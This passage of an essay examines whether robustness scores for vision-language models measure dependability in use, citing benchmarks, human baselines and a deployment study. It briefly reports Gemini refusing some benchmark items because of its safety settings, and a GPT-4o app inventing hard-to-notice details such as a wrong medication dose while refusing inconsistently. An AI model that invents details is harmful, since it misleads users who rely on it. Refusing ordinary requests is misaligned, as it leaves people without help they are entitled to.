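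A general ranking should therefore report confidence beside accuracy, preferably with both ECE and AUROC for each severity. Confidence belongs inside a combined score when the tester knows what the system will do with it. Suppose a system declines to answer doubtful questions, a right answer is worth 1, an error costs $k$ and declining costs nothing. If the system answers a share $c$ of questions and gets a share $a$ of those right, its average value is

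$$c\,\left[a - k(1-a)\right].$$

Basavaraj and Chandel tested a rule of this kind, under which a model declines to answer if its answer changes when the documents are removed. When the document contradicts the image, InternVL3 gets 54% right if it answers every question. With the rule, it answers 62% of the questions and gets 82% of those right, which is a better result if the penalty for an error is more than about a tenth of the credit for a right answer. When the document is correct and the image is heavily blurred, the model answers only 46% of the questions under the rule, and its accuracy on them hardly changes. Declining is then worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is several dozen times the credit for a right answer.

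## Do the scores measure dependability in use?

Someone who chooses a VLM by its combined score usually hopes that a higher score means more dependable answers in use. That conclusion depends on five assumptions:

1. The perturbations in the test resemble the faults in users' images.
2. The perturbed images still contain the answers to the questions.
3. Clean accuracy C and perturbed accuracy P differ only because of the image.
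4. Another reasonable benchmark would rank the models in much the same way.
5. The score predicts how well the models do in deployment.

Whether they hold is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a score measures the property that its designers say it measures.

### Synthetic corruptions and real photos

*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) directly compares the effects of synthetic and real faults on image classifiers. Bafghi and Gurari labelled the objects in 8,900 photos that blind people took to find out what was in them. They tested 90 ImageNet classifiers on the synthetic faults of ImageNet-C and on the photos with quality flaws. The line through the results has a slope of 0.56, so a ten-point lead on ImageNet-C goes with a lead of five or six points on the flawed photos. The slope is 0.69 for bright images and 0.42 for blurred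 ones.

A slope below 1 need not change the ranking, because it can shrink every gap between models by the same factor. The ranking changes when models lie off the line, as classifiers trained on larger datasets do. On average, they are 4.6 points more accurate on the flawed photos than their ImageNet-C results predict, so ImageNet-C underrates them. Bafghi and Gurari also suspect that classifiers with special robustness training are over-optimised for synthetic corruptions, but their averages don't really support this, since those classifiers are only 0.2 points below the line.

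Image flaws explain only a small part of the loss in accuracy. On average, the classifiers' accuracy is about 42 points lower on the flawed photos than on ImageNet, but it is also about 32 points lower on the photos *without* flaws. About three quarters of the loss must therefore come from other differences, such as the objects in the photos and how people framed the scene. Adding blur to ImageNet images doesn't reproduce those differences, so C and P can both be too optimistic. The gap may be smaller for VLMs, which learn from much more varied images than these classifiers did.

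For VLMs, the product photos of Garg and colleagues show how much the choice of faults matters. These are the accuracies of two of their models, in percent:

| Photos | Number | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 729 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Blur only | 143 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Several flaws | 670 | 36.1 | 27.8 |
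| All flawed photos | 1,130 | 44.1 | 36.1 |

If P came from blurred photos alone, Molmo would be slightly ahead on both C and P, so it would win at every clean weight. When P comes from all the flawed photos, Llama wins unless the clean weight is above 0.92. Much of the difference comes from rotation, which ImageNet-C doesn't include. Most of the flawed photos also have more than one flaw, unlike the images in most benchmarks.

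The weakness of such photos is that the good and bad ones show different products, so C and P are no longer a matched pair. Some of the drop may come from harder products. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, try to get both realism and pairing. Their benchmark has 7,183 questions about scenes that a robot might see, with difficulties such as glare, shadow, transparent objects and clutter. They took 4,587 of the images from existing datasets or new photos, and made the other 2,596 by having an AI image editor add a difficulty to an ordinary picture. Annotators checked that the question still made sense and relabelled the image if it didn't. The edited images allow a paired comparison, which Wu and colleagues report as an average for each model family:

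| Family | Original | Edited | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3 | 40.1 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5 | 36.8 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0 | 35.5 | 0.70 |
| Molmo2 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 0.94 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 0.99 |

The Qwen models lose 15 to 24 points under changes that could plausibly occur in a kitchen or workshop. InternVL3.5's retention of 0.99 is probably a floor effect. Many of the benchmark's questions require the model to mark an object with a box, which counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box almost perfectly. InternVL3.5 models succeed at most 0.5% of the time, so changing the images can barely lower their scores on these questions.

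Wu and colleagues acknowledge that AI editing can leave artefacts, which may themselves confuse a model. Photographing the same scene twice, as R-Bench does for some of its corruptions, avoids these artefacts but takes far more work.

### Questions that nobody can answer

A perturbation can remove the information that a question asks about. Suppose this happens to a share $u$ of the questions. If a model has accuracy $A$ on the remaining questions and guesses on the impossible ones with chance accuracy $g$, then

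$$P = (1-u)A + ug.$$

Now suppose the model loses nothing on the questions that are still answerable, so that $A = C$. Its retention is

$$\frac{P}{C} = 1 - u\left(1 - \frac{g}{C}\right).$$

With $u$ = 0.10 and $g$ = 0.25, retention is 0.93 for a model with 80% clean accuracy and 0.96 for one with 40%. The more accurate model looks less robust, even though neither has become worse at anything it could reasonably do.

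Including impossible questions in P also rewards guessing over honestly declining to answer. A model that declines gains nothing, while one that guesses gains $ug$, or 2.5 points in this example. Testers should therefore remove these questions from P and report separately how often each model declines them. If the answer is still in the image, declining is a failure, though usually a less harmful one than a confident error.

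That separate figure would probably be poor. *MoHoBench* (2025) includes a test with 1,000 questions that can't be answered even from a clear image. The models still tended to answer after three kinds of image corruption. They declined more often when the image was blank.

Testing people on the questions is a straightforward way to find any that are impossible to answer. In *WOVEN* (2026), a study of how VLMs model changing scenes, three people averaged 98.0% on 1,000 perturbed items, so almost all of those were still answerable. They averaged 92.3% on 990 standard items, but the two sets are different, so the higher score on perturbed items doesn't mean that the perturbations helped. In DriveBench, by contrast, corruption lowered human drivers' scores too, so some of the models' losses there may be ones that anyone would suffer.

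Human baselines are often missing, though, and they depend on how people see the images. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports on visual question answering benchmarks and found that 52 gave no human baseline. They also asked people 960 unperturbed questions under four viewing conditions. Accuracy was 66.9% when people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Of 20 VLMs, 13 outscored people in the first of these two conditions, but only six did in the second.

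Tests of people on clean and perturbed images should keep the viewing conditions the same for both and allow zooming. V\*, a benchmark of small details in large images, has a published human accuracy of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues measured 60.6% at best, with images shown at a fixed size on a screen. They used a sample of the questions and two answer options instead of the original format, so the figures aren't fully comparable. But the gap is a good reason not to discard a question just because people missed it on a small picture.

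People can also fail where a model succeeds. For *Quantifying the Effects of Image Degradation on LVLM Benchmark Results Systematically*, a 2025 conference paper, Urbanski and Peters blurred page images of 720 tasks from the SAT, a US university admission exam. They set the highest severity to match the worst flaws they had found in real photos of text. At that level the text is practically illegible to people, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro still did about as well as two smaller models did on unblurred pages. It may have read text that people can't, or recognised exam questions that were already public. So if people can answer a perturbed question, the image still contains the information needed, but a model might find that information even when people can't.

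### Differences that don't come from the image

Memorised test questions can make retention too high or too low. Suppose that, without memorisation, a model can answer 70% of the questions on clean images and 50% on perturbed ones, for a retention of 0.71. It has also memorised the answers to a random tenth of the questions. If it recalls them from the wording of the question alone, its clean accuracy C rises to 73% and its perturbed accuracy P to 55%, so retention rises to 0.75. If it recalls them only when it sees the clean image, C rises to 73% but P stays at 50%, so retention falls to 0.68.

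To check for memorised answers, Cheng and colleagues ran OCR-Robust without its images on GPT-5.4, which answered about 17% of the questions correctly. Many of these could legitimately be answered from the text alone, such as mathematics problems with all the numbers in the question. After removing them, Cheng and colleagues suspected memorisation or leakage for 10% of the document questions and about 5% of those on charts, tables and geometry. This check can detect answers that a model recalls from the wording of a question, but not those it recalls only when it sees the original picture. New photos that have never been online are the safest protection against both kinds of recall.

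Resizing is another problem, because it can in effect turn the same blurred photo into a different perturbation for each model. If a model shrinks a photo from 3,000 pixels wide to 750 before processing it, a blur with a radius of four pixels shrinks to about one pixel and may hardly matter. A model that cuts the photo into tiles at full resolution gets the whole blur, along with more of the detail that survives it. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* suggests that processing at several scales may partly compensate for blur, but notes that the models compared also differ in size and numerical precision.

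For a buyer, resizing is part of the product, so P is still the right figure if the test images are about as large as the users' photos. Resizing matters more to a researcher who wants to know why one model is more robust. Small benchmark images can be misleading for both.

Image quality can also affect how testers read and grade answers. If a model hedges more when the picture is bad, an automatic answer extractor may find no valid option and count an error, even if the model described the object correctly. Borszukovszki and colleagues checked all answers by hand because their models didn't always follow the requested format. In eight cases, Gemini refused to answer because the image conflicted with its safety settings.

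A lenient judge makes the drop look smaller. If it accepts a share $\lambda$ of wrong answers as right, the measured drop is

$$(1-\lambda)(C-P).$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.1, a fall from 80% to 60% is scored as a fall from 82% to 64%. How serious this is depends on the task. Cheng and colleagues reviewed all 367 cases in which GPT-4o had acted as judge and disagreed with it in only three, but the answers it judged were mostly short. Garg and colleagues had four researchers grade 7,436 captions because an AI judge might accept a nearly correct description, such as Diet Coke for Coke Zero.

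Some differences in score are variation between runs. Cheng and colleagues report two clean accuracies for GPT-5.1 on the same 482 document questions, 60.6% in the main results and 61.6% in the pilot with combined perturbations. That difference of 1 point, or five questions, is larger than the 0.8 points GPT-5.1 loses on average under perturbation. Running the clean test several times would show how much of a small drop is due to the perturbations.

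Other results may be mistakes. Xing and colleagues report Phi-3-Vision's overall score on MathVista and its scores in 12 categories. All 13 scores are the same for foggy images as for clean ones, while motion blur lowers the overall score from 45.2 to 32.5. Either the model received the images without fog or someone copied the wrong row. Including the fog result raises average retention from 0.83 over the other four corruptions to 0.86 over all five. A tester can check whether the fog was applied by saving a few images exactly as the model receives them.

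### Two benchmarks and five shared models

OCR-Robust and RoboStressBench both test VLMs on degraded images, and five model names appear in both. The table gives overall accuracy on RoboStressBench and P on the OCR-Robust document questions, calculated from the published clean accuracy and retention. The last column is for a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step, which Cheng and colleagues tried on three of the five:

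| Model | RoboStressBench | OCR-Robust | OCR-Robust, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 43.2 | 46.2 | 75.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 32.9 | 53.9 | 69.4 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 32.1 | 49.1 | – |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 29.9 | 52.4 | – |

Seven of the ten pairs of models change order between the first two columns. Both Qwen models score higher than all three InternVL models on RoboStressBench and lower than all three on OCR-Robust. This is weak evidence, because two random rankings of five models would disagree at least this much about a quarter of the time. The five models also come from only two families, so this is closer to a comparison of two models than of five.

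Most of the disagreement between the benchmarks seems to come from the kinds of question they ask rather than from robustness. Ranking the models by clean accuracy on OCR-Robust gives nearly the same order as ranking them by P, so the InternVL models are mainly better at these document questions when told to answer directly. On RoboStressBench they are poor at marking objects in both clean and perturbed images. Saxena and colleagues used the same perturbations on MMBench and MMMU-Pro, and their results also suggest that the type of question matters. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B has a higher P than InternVL3.5-4B (86.5 against 82.8), while on MMMU-Pro it is far behind InternVL3.5-14B. A buyer should therefore probably look for a benchmark with the right kind of question before considering its perturbations.

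Changing the prompt affects the ranking about as much as changing the benchmark. When the models are prompted to reason step by step, InternVL3.5-8B drops from first to last of the three on both clean and perturbed images, and the ranking matches the one on RoboStressBench. The prompt can't fully explain why the original rankings differed, because Wu and colleagues limited replies to 64 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning.

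The shared names also may not refer to the same models. Wu and colleagues don't specify whether they used the standard Qwen3-VL models or the versions trained to reason at length. The reasoning versions lead all the InternVL models on OCR-Robust too, so if Wu and colleagues used those, only one of the ten pairs would change order. The 64-token limit makes the standard versions more likely, but benchmark papers should give exact model versions.

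### From the benchmark to deployment

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a VLM did in everyday use. For two weeks, 20 blind or low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o and made 551 diary entries. The app's first descriptions of their photos were very accurate, averaging 2.9 out of 3. But when people asked about details, 22.2% of the responses were wrong, and the model declined to answer in another 10.8% of cases. For text and graphics, 34.6% of the responses contained an invented detail, which was sometimes hard to notice, such as a wrong medication dose. Participants still rated the answers as trustworthy, with an average of 3.76 out of 5.

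The study covers one model and doesn't link its results to a robustness score, so it can't show whether a higher-scoring model would have served these people better. It does show that a model can be excellent at one task and unreliable at another on photos from the same users. About 67% of the responses were right if refusals count as errors, and about 75% if refusals are excluded. Perturbing the images wouldn't reveal inconsistency in refusals unrelated to image quality, as when the app read out names or addresses for one person but refused to for another.

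A deployed system may also include more than the tested model. Wu and colleagues built a tool that detects what is wrong with an image, has an image editor correct it, and gives both versions to the VLM. The tool raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on RoboStressBench from 43.2% to 49.0%, almost matching the 8B model without the tool. A company that repairs images first, or asks users to retake bad photos, may get a different ranking from the published one.

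Cheng and colleagues write that they don't aim to simulate real-world degradation, and Wu and colleagues warn against treating their results as proof that a model is ready for deployment. Neither paper compares its scores with how models perform in use, and the same seems true of the other combined scores discussed so far.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies ideas about construct validity from the social sciences to computational systems. Two kinds of evidence it describes are especially relevant here. A score has *predictive validity* if it predicts a relevant outcome that isn't part of the score, and *discriminant validity* if it isn't merely measuring something else, which here would mostly be general ability.

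A study could test both at once. Researchers would calculate the combined scores of many models, then run those models on the same random sample of real user photos, with the users' questions. People would grade the answers and record how serious each error was. The combined score would have to predict these results better than C alone does, on models and photos that weren't used to choose its weights. Correlation with the results wouldn't be enough, because C alone would probably correlate with them too.

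Such a study needs more models than most benchmarks test. With ten models, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the true correlation could be zero or very strong. With 30 models, the interval is still 0.31 to 0.79. The researchers would also have to repeat the study for other uses, since a score that predicts success with photos of groceries may not predict it with X-rays or road scenes.

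A buyer who has a graded sample of such photos can compare the models' accuracy on it and doesn't need the combined score. The validation would mainly help people who can't collect their own sample, provided their photos and questions are similar to those in the study.
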